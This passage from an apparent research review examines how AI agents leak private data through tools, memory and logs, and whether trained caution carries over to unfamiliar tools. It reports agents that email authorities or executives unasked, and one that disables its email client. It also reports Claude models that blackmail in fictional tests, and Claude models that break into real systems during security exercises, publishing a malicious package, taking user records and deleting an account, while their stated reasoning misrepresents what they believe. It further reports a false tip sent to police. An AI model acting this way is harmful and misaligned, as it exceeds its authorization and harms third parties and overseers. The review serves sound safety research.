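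Logs create a similar problem, even though the agent never decides to save anything. The platforms record every tool call with its arguments, and they hide passwords on screen but not in the log file. In ten tasks, the user asks the agent to review recent logs, and the agent may repeat a password from an earlier call. Niu and colleagues scored security from 0 to 1. On SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added protections, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. SeClaw kept fuller records than the other platforms, so a model that didn't censor its own arguments left more sensitive information in the logs. In Gaver's terms, this is a hidden affordance, because a tool that sends an email also writes to a file that its description doesn't mention.

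SeClaw also gave agents a notification tool with a `body` field, whereas on OpenClaw they wrote notifications as ordinary prose. Niu and colleagues report that passwords then appeared in this field "because the schema demands it", but the field would accept a censored password too. Some models probably took the field as a request for the full details, as they did with the optional fields on booking forms. SeClaw differed from OpenClaw in several other ways, so the separate effect of this change is hard to judge. On tasks where passwords could leave the system, GPT-5.4's leakage rate fell from 68% on OpenClaw to 14% on SeClaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32% to 41%.

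### Facts saved for one purpose and used for another

Once a fact is in memory, the agent has to decide when to use it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with invented users, each with more than 100 stored facts about matters such as health, money, legal affairs and relationships. The model carries out tasks for them, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. For each task, the benchmark marks which facts are necessary and which are inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the benchmark and gives medical history in a loan application as an example of an inappropriate fact.

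In *CIMemories*, the same fact can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so a model can't do well by always keeping health information secret or by sharing everything it remembers. This makes the benchmark a good match for contextual integrity. The paper reports that leading models of 2025 disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. That is the worst result, but it counts individual facts. *AgentLeak* counted a whole run as a leak if it contained one forbidden field, which makes high rates much easier to reach.

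Memory may make this mistake more likely by omitting the context in which the user shared a fact. Dana might mention her epilepsy while asking about a medicine's side effects, and her assistant might store only "Dana has epilepsy". *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes earlier remedies for assuming that memory has to be a flat list, which leaves the model to infer where each item is relevant. On this view, the format of the memory is partly responsible for the mistake. A note could record why the user shared the fact, just as a tool description could name its recipient.

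Models also use memories inappropriately when no third party is involved. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions on one subject along with memories about others, such as a medical question with memories of the user's schooling. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of cases. Ordinary use would produce a lower rate, because the researchers searched for combinations that made other models fail and kept the most effective ones. The answers went back to the user, who already knew the facts, so they weren't disclosures. But an assistant that mentions Dana's epilepsy when she asks about hotels is more likely to mention it when it writes to a hotel.

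Telling a model to ignore its memory would prevent all of this but make the memory useless. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included questions that the model could answer well only by using what it remembered. GPT-5.2 had the fewest irrelevant intrusions, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. The two abilities were only weakly related across models, so being good at one doesn't seem to make a model much worse at the other.

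*BenchPreS* tests how models use a user's preferences, rather than private facts, in messages to third parties. A user may like jokes and emojis when talking to an assistant but not in a letter to a tax office. Even leading models had trouble telling when to apply such preferences, and the models that followed them most faithfully also applied them most often where they didn't belong. Models could similarly include private facts where they don't belong if training rewards them for showing that they remember the user.

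### Unrequested reports

Agents don't always hold back when a message has a named recipient either. They sometimes send information to outsiders without being asked, because they have found evidence of wrongdoing. *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a benchmark that Theo Browne built after Anthropic reported that Claude 4 might alert the authorities if told to take initiative. The benchmark gives models evidence of misconduct and tools they could use to report it. In the version with email, a log and an instruction to act boldly, models contacted the government 77.8% of the time.

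These models could hardly have mistaken the email tool for an internal channel, since they chose the address themselves. Because they were told to act boldly, the figure is a poor estimate of what agents do in ordinary work, but it shows that an agent may disclose information because of who will receive it. By the standard set out earlier, such an agent is responding to the destination, though it may still be wrong about the evidence or about whether the recipient should have the information.

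The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reported a problem inside the organization. The model worked as an assistant called Atlas in a fictional Anthropic safety team, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. It was instructed, among other things, to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". After finding conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model, Atlas raised the matter with members of the team and then, without being asked, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The designers built this single scenario to provoke such a response, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this elsewhere. Still, reporting to colleagues and then to the head of the company is a much smaller disclosure than reporting to the police or a newspaper.

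The tools available may affect whether an agent reports wrongdoing, and to whom. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the European Union's whistleblowing directive requires effective channels for reporting both within an organization and to a competent authority. It also warns that sharing information outside the proper channels can have grave consequences, and that the law has yet to settle who is liable when software does so. An agent that can communicate only through a general email tool has no channel marked as the proper one, so it has to choose an address itself or stay silent.

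A missing tool can also lead an agent to take more drastic action than the situation requires. In a case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent trying to keep some information confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client altogether. It did not properly check whether the information was gone.

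## Whether caution learned on some tools carries over to others

An agent that always asks its user before sending an email may have learned that messages can't be taken back, or only that it should ask before using a tool called `send_email`. Nobody can tell which until the agent gets a new tool. Outsiders seldom know which tools a commercial model was trained on, but researchers who train their own models do, so they can test those models on tools that weren't in the training.

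### Labelling tools by their effects

*Small agents should know what their tools do*, by Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych, does this with EffectWorld, a simulated office where each tool has a label for its effect on the world. The table gives the four labels, with examples from the office and from an online shop used only in testing.

| Effect | What a call does | Office tools | Shop tools | Rule |
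|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Estimate delivery | Don't call it for a value already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events, list emails | Search products, get order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected later | Create or move an event | Add to cart, change delivery address | Read the current data first |
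| Destructive | Makes a change that can't be taken back | Delete event, send email | Place, cancel or refund an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox. This is stricter than MCP's destructive hint, which wouldn't apply to Dana's `send_message`. But `web_search` would still be a read tool, as under MCP, so none of the rules would make an agent ask before searching.

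The model doesn't normally see the labels. Its system prompt states the rules in words, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. A scripted user answers the model's questions. A program then replays each run and counts the destructive calls the user had not confirmed.

### From the office to the shop

Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to imitate about 6,000 office runs and 15,000 public examples of tool use. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. After training, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls.

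The habit also held for new kinds of office request. On a harder set of tasks, about half of which were of kinds not seen in training, rule violations fell from 0.15 per task to less than 0.01. The trained model didn't ask every time, though. When the user said there was no need to ask before cancelling an event, it went ahead and succeeded 96% of the time, up from 32%.

The shop has 17 tools that share no names, arguments or types of data with the office tools, but the same rules apply. The table shows how several versions of the model did on 547 shop tasks.

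| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 74% |
| Office training, unfiltered public examples | 37 | 79% |
| Office training, filtered public examples | 24 | 83% |
| Filtered, plus effect labels and some renamed tools | 19 | 84% |
| Filtered, plus tasks whose tool is missing | 42 | 78% |
| Filtered, plus requests that the tools offered almost fit | 64 | 74% |
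| Filtered, then trained on pairs of good and bad turns | 5 | 67% |

Training on office tasks made the model better at shopping but less careful about it, mostly when making purchases. In 28 tasks that involved a purchase, the first two trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19. When the user then complained about the wording of the answer, they paid again.

### What the habit attached to

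Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model's habit of confirming depended on the names of the office tools. The rules and the kinds of effect were the same in the shop, and the habit had persisted with new requests when the tools were familiar. But the shop also differs from the office in its arguments, data and subject matter. Changing only the names of the office tools at test time would isolate the effect of the names.

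Tool names alone don't easily explain one result. The version with filtered public examples completed 86% of the refunds for delivered orders, which it could do only by asking first, but just 32% of the purchases, even though both tools were equally new to it. Some of the habit of asking first may have carried over because of what the tools do. Perhaps a refund is enough like cancelling a meeting, which the office runs had taught the model to confirm, while a purchase is more like creating an event, which it had learned to do straight away.

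Before training, Qwen3-4B already asked before most irreversible shop actions, and attachment to names also can't explain why it asked less afterward. The example runs used in training finish each task in as few calls and turns as possible, and asking a question adds a turn. The trained versions tended to skip looking up an order before changing its delivery address, and success on those tasks fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%. They also became more likely to call tools in general. On a standard test in which none of the available tools can fulfill the request, the model correctly declined 89% of the time before training and 75% after.

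Kovalenko and Redchych tried to make the learned caution depend less on tool names. They wrote each tool's effect into its description, in the style of MCP's annotations, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office runs, using one of two sets of synonyms. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could easily be chance. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. They acknowledge that the renaming may have been too limited to test the idea properly.

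To restore declining, Kovalenko and Redchych added 1,500 requests for which the tools on offer were close in topic but couldn't do the job, with a polite refusal as the right answer. The model again declined about 90% of the time on the standard test, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64. They suggest that the model learned to decline when a tool doesn't fit and call it when it does, without the option of asking a question first. Trained this way, Dana's assistant could learn not to book a flight with a hotel tool, but still pay for the hotel without asking her.

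Training on pairs of good and bad turns reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, so a model can become more cautious in the shop without training there. But that version also completed far fewer tasks, so some of its caution may come from attempting less.

These counts are noisy. Each of the main versions comes from a single training run, and repeating another recipe with a different random seed changed its count from 16 to 53. A difference such as 24 against 42 therefore means little by itself. The rise after office training is more believable because three other small models showed it too, going from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. But those models had completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks before training, so their counts started low partly because they did so little.

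Confirming every call also protects less than it seems to. The scripted user approves every proposal it recognizes, including one about the wrong person. In office tasks where two contacts shared a first name, none of the versions asked which one the user meant, and one version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. An assistant like this might well send Dana's dates to the Tom in human resources. The confirmation rule doesn't cover what a message contains, so a confirmed email could still mention her epilepsy.

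### Renaming the actions

EffectWorld measures a form of safety, whereas research that isolates the effect of names mostly measures competence, meaning whether the agent can still do its task. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on recordings of a stronger model at work, which is one of the most common ways to make an agent. They renamed the actions in 16 simulated environments without changing the tasks or what each action did. One version used synonyms, so that `click` became `press`, and the other used meaningless symbols. Both versions kept a detailed description of every action, so an agent that read the descriptions had the information it needed to use the actions.

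The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B in three of the environments, before and after fine-tuning on recordings that used the original names.

| Environment | Fine-tuned | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | No | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| | Yes | 51 | 37 | 38 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | No | 60 | 55 | 51 |
| | Yes | 86 | 67 | 60 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | No | 11 | 13 | 15 |
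| | Yes | 86 | 80 | 85 |

Across the four models that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, renaming lowered scores by an average of 14 to 24 points in ALFWorld and 21 to 31 in SciWorld. Before fine-tuning, the same models lost at most 4 and 7 points, respectively. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned models still did better than the originals even with new names, so they had learned something about the tasks themselves. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original once the names changed. Training on one interface had made it worse at another, much as office training made Kovalenko and Redchych's model less careful in the shop.

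Some agents kept using the old names even after the environment rejected them. One that had learned to write `click` went on doing so although the error message told it to use `press`. To measure this, Gu and colleagues offered agents both names for each action and counted how often they used each. Over K tasks,

interface reliance = exp[(1/K) × Σ log((uses of old name + 1) / (uses of new name + 1))]

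An agent with no preference scores 1. An agent that used the old name nine times and the new name once in every task would score 10/2 = 5. In another version of ALFWorld, two models that other researchers had fine-tuned scored 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without that fine-tuning scored 0.96 and 1.23.

A preference for the old names doesn't explain every failure. The middle-sized AgentLM model fell from 61 points to 4 in a version of WebShop when synonyms replaced the names, but its interface reliance score there was 1.00. Something else about the interface may have caused the drop.

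Gu and colleagues found that agents relied less on names when they had few actions to learn and many examples of each. More training sometimes helped too. Over eight passes through the data, Qwen3-8B first grew more dependent on the names in a database environment, then partly recovered. These results cover only task scores. Pan and colleagues found that nonsense words in tool specifications barely weakened a model's refusal signal, which may seem to conflict with these results, but they hadn't first trained the models on particular tools.

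### Training a model to read the description

An earlier remedy is to make names useless during training. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaced function and parameter names in the training examples with random strings and changed the correct answers to match. It kept the descriptions, so the model had to read them to pick the right function. When the researchers hid the names in a test, their model lost much less accuracy than an earlier one trained on ordinary names. Heavier masking slowed learning on the benchmark the training data came from but improved results on a different one. These results, too, measure competence with tools rather than caution.

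*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that comes closer to caution. The test kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the description to forbid using the tool. Compared with ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30 points before fine-tuning and by 50 points after it, so fine-tuning had made the model more likely to go by the name despite an explicit ban. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of imitation, did better. Lv and colleagues think this is because failed calls reduce the reward, which forces these models to read the descriptions.

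Rewording names and documentation in part of the fine-tuning data cut the loss from 50 points to 15, and adding examples of errors and impossible tasks cut it to 4. The altered examples made up 30% of the data. In EffectWorld, the renamed office runs made up just under 10%, which may be one reason renaming did so little there. Another may be that Kovalenko and Redchych alternated between two fixed sets of synonyms, while Lv and colleagues generated varied new wordings automatically. It may also be easier to teach a model which tool to call than when to ask first. Kovalenko and Redchych propose renaming every tool in every run as a next step.

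When a tool's description is vague, its name may be the only clue to who will receive the data, and a model taught to ignore names would miss it.

### Safety training with more tools and larger models

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models for safety on a much wider range of tools, using reinforcement learning with 805 tools in 82 simulated environments. The reward depended on which tools the model called, what it put in the arguments, what it told the user, and whether it helped. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B behaved unsafely on four separate benchmarks, along with results for a version that only imitated another model's safe runs.

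| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation of safe runs | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (general safety failures) | 61% | 44% | 16% |
| InjecAgent (instructions planted in tool results) | 6% | 22% | 0.1% |
| AgentHarm (openly harmful requests) | 53% | 8% | 0% |
| AgentSecurityBench (instructions planted in the prompt) | 91% | 83% | 47% |

This is evidence that safety training can carry over to new tests, and the model lost only about 4 points on a benchmark of ordinary tool use. The gains were smaller for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose average rate fell from 37% to 28%. But the training tools came from existing benchmarks and datasets, so the test tools may not have been very new to the models. Loye and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with two simpler rewards, which cut Qwen3-8B's average rate on the four benchmarks from 53% to 24% and 26%, while the full reward cut it to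 16%. The full reward's extra detail therefore accounts for only part of the gain. These comparisons didn't vary the number of tools, so they don't show how much the wide range of tools helped.

The imitation column shows that a model can gain one kind of caution and lose another, as in the shop. After copying safe runs, Qwen3-8B refused far more harmful requests but became more likely to obey planted instructions, some of which are meant to steal private data. GLM-4.7-Flash's rate of obeying such instructions rose from 0.4% to 36%.

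Other tests of transfer are easier to pass. *AgentAlign* (2025) built safety training around 42 abstract tool capabilities, such as managing files and creating images, and every model it trained improved on ToolSword, a separate benchmark. But ToolSword consists mostly of requests for harmful information, and the models already refused 58% to 96% of them before the training. In the pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins*, refusals learned in plain text sometimes reduced harmful page fetches, but those requests also had an obvious harmful purpose. *AgentBoundary* (2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to correct another agent's reasoning before that agent acts, and tests it on families of tasks not used in training. The model sees the tools' names but not the arguments, so it could catch a private detail only if the agent's reasoning mentioned it.

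The best evidence from larger models is from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios where they had tools and a strong goal. It traces much of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough for models people mainly talked to, but not for agents.

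One remedy was to add tool definitions to the chat exercises and make the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, and the user's message stayed the same. With these changes, scores on the fictional scenarios improved faster. The post describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction, but as small but significant in its results section. Because the tools and the prompts changed together, the tools may account for only part of the improvement. But if just having tools present during safety training helps, some of Claude's earlier caution probably depended on the conversation looking like a plain chat.

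Their other results suggest that caution can carry over from chat to tools if the training teaches the reasons for it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant behaved well, only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on chats in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked at least as well, with a small fraction of the data and no tool calls. It also helped much more on a broader safety assessment than training on the look-alike scenarios did.

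Even so, some of Claude's good behaviour depended on the AI being called Claude. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the story gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had partly stepped out of the character its safety training had shaped.

### How far the small-model results reach

The EffectWorld models have at most 4 billion parameters, and their training covered nine kinds of short office task. Their rates of unconfirmed calls are very weak evidence of what a leading commercial agent would do in a shop, because such an agent has encountered far more tools and may have a firmer habit of asking before it spends money. Within EffectWorld, Qwen3-4B completed 83% of the shop tasks after office training, while the three other models completed 35% to 54%, so skill, at least, seems to carry over better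 in stronger models.

Larger models can still depend on names, though. The largest model Gu and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, saw its WebShop score fall from 50 to 2 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. Llama 2 is now old, and the commercial models were mostly steady. But GPT-5-mini's WebShop score, which barely changed with synonyms, dropped from 36 to 1 with symbols.

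The reason for testing on unfamiliar tools still applies to larger models. Qwen3-4B had a perfect record in the office but had become less careful in the shop, and more office testing would not have revealed the change. None of these studies trained a large model to confirm actions with one set of tools and then checked whether it asked with another. In Dana's case, a developer could train an assistant to confirm before sending emails and calendar invitations, then give it a payment tool and a shared notebook under new names, and count how often it asks before paying for the hotel or writing "epilepsy" where her team can read it.

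## Real tool interfaces and incidents in deployment

The experiments above used tools that researchers had written or chosen for the purpose. Evidence outside the laboratory comes from surveys of how many published tools have the features that caused trouble in experiments, and from reports of incidents in which agents acted on real systems by mistake.

### Free-text fields in GPT actions

People can build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through OpenAI's "actions". *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) explains that each action has a specification, which describes in ordinary language what the service does and what data it takes in and returns. When someone uses the GPT, the software loads this specification into the model's context, much as an MCP client does. All of a GPT's actions share that context, so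 the model could copy data from one company's service into a field sent to another company.

*ArguShield* cites a survey of 2,344 of these specifications by Shayesteh and Wilson, *From Conventional Web Privacy to Agentic Disclosure* (2026). About 865 of them (36.9%) had at least one parameter that accepted weakly constrained free text. The examples given are `query`, `notes` and `context`, the kind of field in which agents have often put private data that the tool did not need.

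The 36.9% figure is hard to turn into a level of risk because it combines fields a service can't work without, such as a search service's `query`, with fields it can usually do without, such as a booking service's `notes`. It also counts specifications, not calls, so an unused service counts as much as a popular one. *ArguShield* doesn't say how Shayesteh and Wilson drew their sample or where they set the threshold for "weakly constrained". The threshold matters because a street address field would probably count as constrained, yet an agent can still write the name of a cancer hospital in it.

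*ArguShield* also tested agents with real specifications, building privacy-sensitive scenarios around the original tool definitions from 26 public MCP servers, including ones for Shopify and GitHub. In 24 of the 26 tasks, the agent sent at least one value that it should have withheld or checked with the user first. The researchers wrote the scenarios and decided what the agent should withhold, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But it suggests that badly designed mock tools weren't the only reason for the high rates in earlier experiments.

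### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed the four true-or-false hints that MCP servers can attach to their tools. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry, taken on 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half, which offered no remote address, because testing those would have meant running strangers' code. They asked the other 9,234 for their tool lists, and just over half replied, with 98,291 tools between them. They did not call any of the tools.

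A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, so the results look very different without it:

| Tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| A destructive hint that applies, because the tool isn't marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
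| A hint that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The most common combination would also suit Dana's `web_search`, and it leaves out disclosure, as all the hints do.

Trofimov and Novikov call the hints too coarse for a different reason. They wanted to know whether an agent could safely retry, cancel or undo a call, and they list eight ways this can go wrong. In one, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has already acted on it. Preventing this requires control over who can see the offer and when, and none of the hints covers that. Every disclosure has the same problem. If Dana's assistant tells Tom about her epilepsy, he will still know about it after the message is deleted.

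*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a smaller survey, found fewer hints. Of the 2,766 tools it examined on 195 working servers, 58.8% had none, compared with 26.0% in the census, or 47.2% without the largest publisher. Part of the remaining gap could be chance, because tools from one server tend to be alike and the largest server in the sample supplied 300 of them. In a set of servers that the same researchers had picked by hand, only 41.5% of tools lacked hints, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate how common hints are.

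In the random sample, every server with tools annotated either all of them or none. This could mean the hints often come from a template rather than from thought about each tool. The hints look slightly more considered in the census. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 77% used more than one combination of hints, though the typical server gave the same combination to about four-fifths of its tools.

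Even accurate hints may have no effect on the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that the software often passes on only a tool's name, description and parameters, so the hints never reach the model. The census therefore describes what servers send to clients, which may differ from what models receive. It also can't show what the tools do, since a server may handle data more or less carefully than its hints suggest.

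### Real systems taken for an exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find hidden text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack.

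| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | Evidence it had | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Real web domains, and protection against bots on a sign-up page | Published a malicious software package | PyPI, the main public repository for Python software; 15 machines that installed the package; a security company whose database it entered |
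| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | Genuine security certificates, but also some replies that seemed too fast to be real | Entered one system, downloaded files and left a script behind | An unrelated company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably a real company that had agreed to take part | A live website with real users and nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company and its users |
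| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Signs that they might be unrelated machines on the same cloud service | Changed settings and read personal information | A third party and one person associated with it |

The second column relies on the models' written reasoning and on their answers when researchers replayed the transcripts and questioned them. Only Mythos 5 published anything. The others mostly took data or changed records, so their cases are better evidence about reading and acting than about sending.

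The models had reason to believe at first that they were in an exercise, because the operator had told them so, and an agent should normally be able to trust its operator about what its tools connect to. If a developer told Dana's assistant that `send_message` delivered only to a test inbox, but had connected it to her real account, the developer would bear much of the blame for a message to Tom about her epilepsy. It is harder to say how the assistant should respond when Tom writes back.

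### False belief or recklessness

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that the models' statements had been too weak a basis for this conclusion.

There is considerable evidence against taking Mythos 5's statements at face value. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% of the evidence as real, while its reasoning treated the systems as simulated 72% of the time and ignored the question in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because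 only the copies were asked directly, but that can't explain why the original so often took the opposite view.

At one point Mythos 5 reasoned that the sign-up page looked like the real internet and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong. One step later it was fairly confident that the site was simulated. When researchers paused a replay at that step and asked how likely the target was to be real, it answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% when they asked why it was continuing despite that chance.

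Anthropic also edited three of the transcripts, changing only the evidence about who was at the other end, and let the models continue. The tools and the task stayed the same, so this comes close to the sink half of the label-by-sink test.

| Model | Evidence in the transcript | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Unedited | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
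| | A plain statement that it was real | 0% |
| Research model, on recognizing a company's name | Unedited | 94.5% |
| | An invented name in place of the real one | 100% |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the company | Unedited | 69% |
| | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

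The signs of reality did register with Mythos 5. They raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. If its actions depended only on its belief about the target, the rate would be

P(act) = P(simulated) × P(act | simulated) + P(real) × P(act | real)

The plain statement brought the rate to zero, so the last term is roughly zero. If, for example, the new evidence had raised P(real) from 10% to 50%, the rate should have fallen from 45% to 25%. It did not fall, so either Mythos 5 wrote "might be real" without changing its estimate much, or its estimate had little influence on what it did. The first would be a biased belief about the tool, and the second would be recklessness. Anthropic thinks both were present.

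The table shows zero after the plain statement, but Mythos 5 gave up only the original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch worked 90% of the time if it came just before the model's next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions build up a kind of momentum. This would matter for Dana, whose instruction not to share her diagnosis might come many steps before the assistant writes to a hotel.

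Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It already knew that the company was real, so further proof didn't change its behavior, but it assumed that it had permission to access the system. A notice forbidding access usually stopped it from attacking, although it sometimes kept reading pages. When asked who had authorized it to test a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. In terms of contextual integrity, it identified the recipient correctly but was wrong about the conditions. An experiment that varied only whether the recipient was real would have made this model look indifferent to consequences, but its responses to the notice and to the question about authorization contradict that.

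The research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real before it reached the wrong conclusion. It also seemed reluctant to go on. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model's original target disappeared and added an explicit option to end the task without penalty, the model gave up within four steps in every replay. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. For both models, part of the problem was a missing or broken way to stop, as with the agent in an earlier section that disabled its email client because it could not delete a message.

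Mistaking a real system for a simulated one could be a by-product of training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified something reckless or dishonest, such as entering made-up payment details, by correctly saying that the site was not real. Anthropic suggests that such training may make its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, but it did not find a definite cause. Mythos 5 also did worse than other recent models after Anthropic left out some exercises that rewarded models for stopping at a legitimate obstacle.

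Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the two newer models took such an action, they had stated that the environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. The simulation therefore can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

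An agent can also act without permission when its test environment is working as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet.

### A false tip to the police

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task from Anthropic that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. The model filled in and submitted a web form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

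CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police received the tip, but Anthropic did not tell them where it came from until October 7, 81 days later. The headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

The tip contained nothing private, and the same words would have been harmless on a practice page. They did harm only because of who received them, so this case fits Dana's diagnosis more closely than the malicious package does. The site's address strongly suggested who the recipient was, but a request for "example" tasks might have suggested that the results didn't matter. The task, the form and the outcome don't show whether the model took the form for practice material, understood that the police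 would read it and submitted it anyway, or never considered the question.

Anthropic could separate these explanations by replaying the run, as it did with the cybersecurity incidents. It could add a sentence to some replays stating that detectives read every submission, and a sentence to others stating that the page was a copy that sent nothing. A model that had been mistaken should stop in the first case and continue in the second, while one that had ignored the recipient would behave the same way in both.

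Anderson also mentions a case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting. Most forms send nothing until someone presses the final button, so an agent can practise filling one in without disclosing anything. But some sites record text as a visitor types it, and an agent cannot easily tell which sites do this.

### How the incidents came to light

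All of these incidents happened during tests or a developer's internal tasks, not while an agent was working for a customer. The models in the cybersecurity exercises were told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and an assistant booking a hotel certainly works under very different conditions.

The incidents also lack a comparison group. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a break-in, but that is not a useful failure rate because it is unclear how many of the other runs reached the internet or left the model with an impossible task. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the three incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". According to the same passage, a model recognized a real target and stopped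 unprompted only in the most recent incident. In the later replays, the same model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was partly luck and is weak evidence of progress.

Replaying edited transcripts makes up for some of this, since each edit can be compared with the unedited version. However, the replays start when the model is already well into its attack, and in longer replays another model simulates the tool results. They are good evidence of what could have stopped a particular run, but much weaker evidence of why it began.

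Finally, Anthropic chose to look for serious harm to outsiders in both of its reviews. The first review missed the Opus 4.6 incident. The second screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe. If a model had put someone's private details into a search query during one of those runs, the query would probably have fallen well below the threshold for disclosure.

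## Changing the interface or the permissions

Developers who want an agent to disclose less can instruct it to be careful, check its calls before they go out, restrict which data may reach which tool, or give it narrower tools. Testing these remedies also provides evidence about the agent. A model that stops leaking when told to could probably have withheld the data all along, but if it stops only because software blocks the call, the result is little evidence of the model's judgement.

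### Instructing the agent or checking its calls

The software in *ArguShield* intercepts each tool call before it leaves, splits the arguments into separate values and checks three things about each one:

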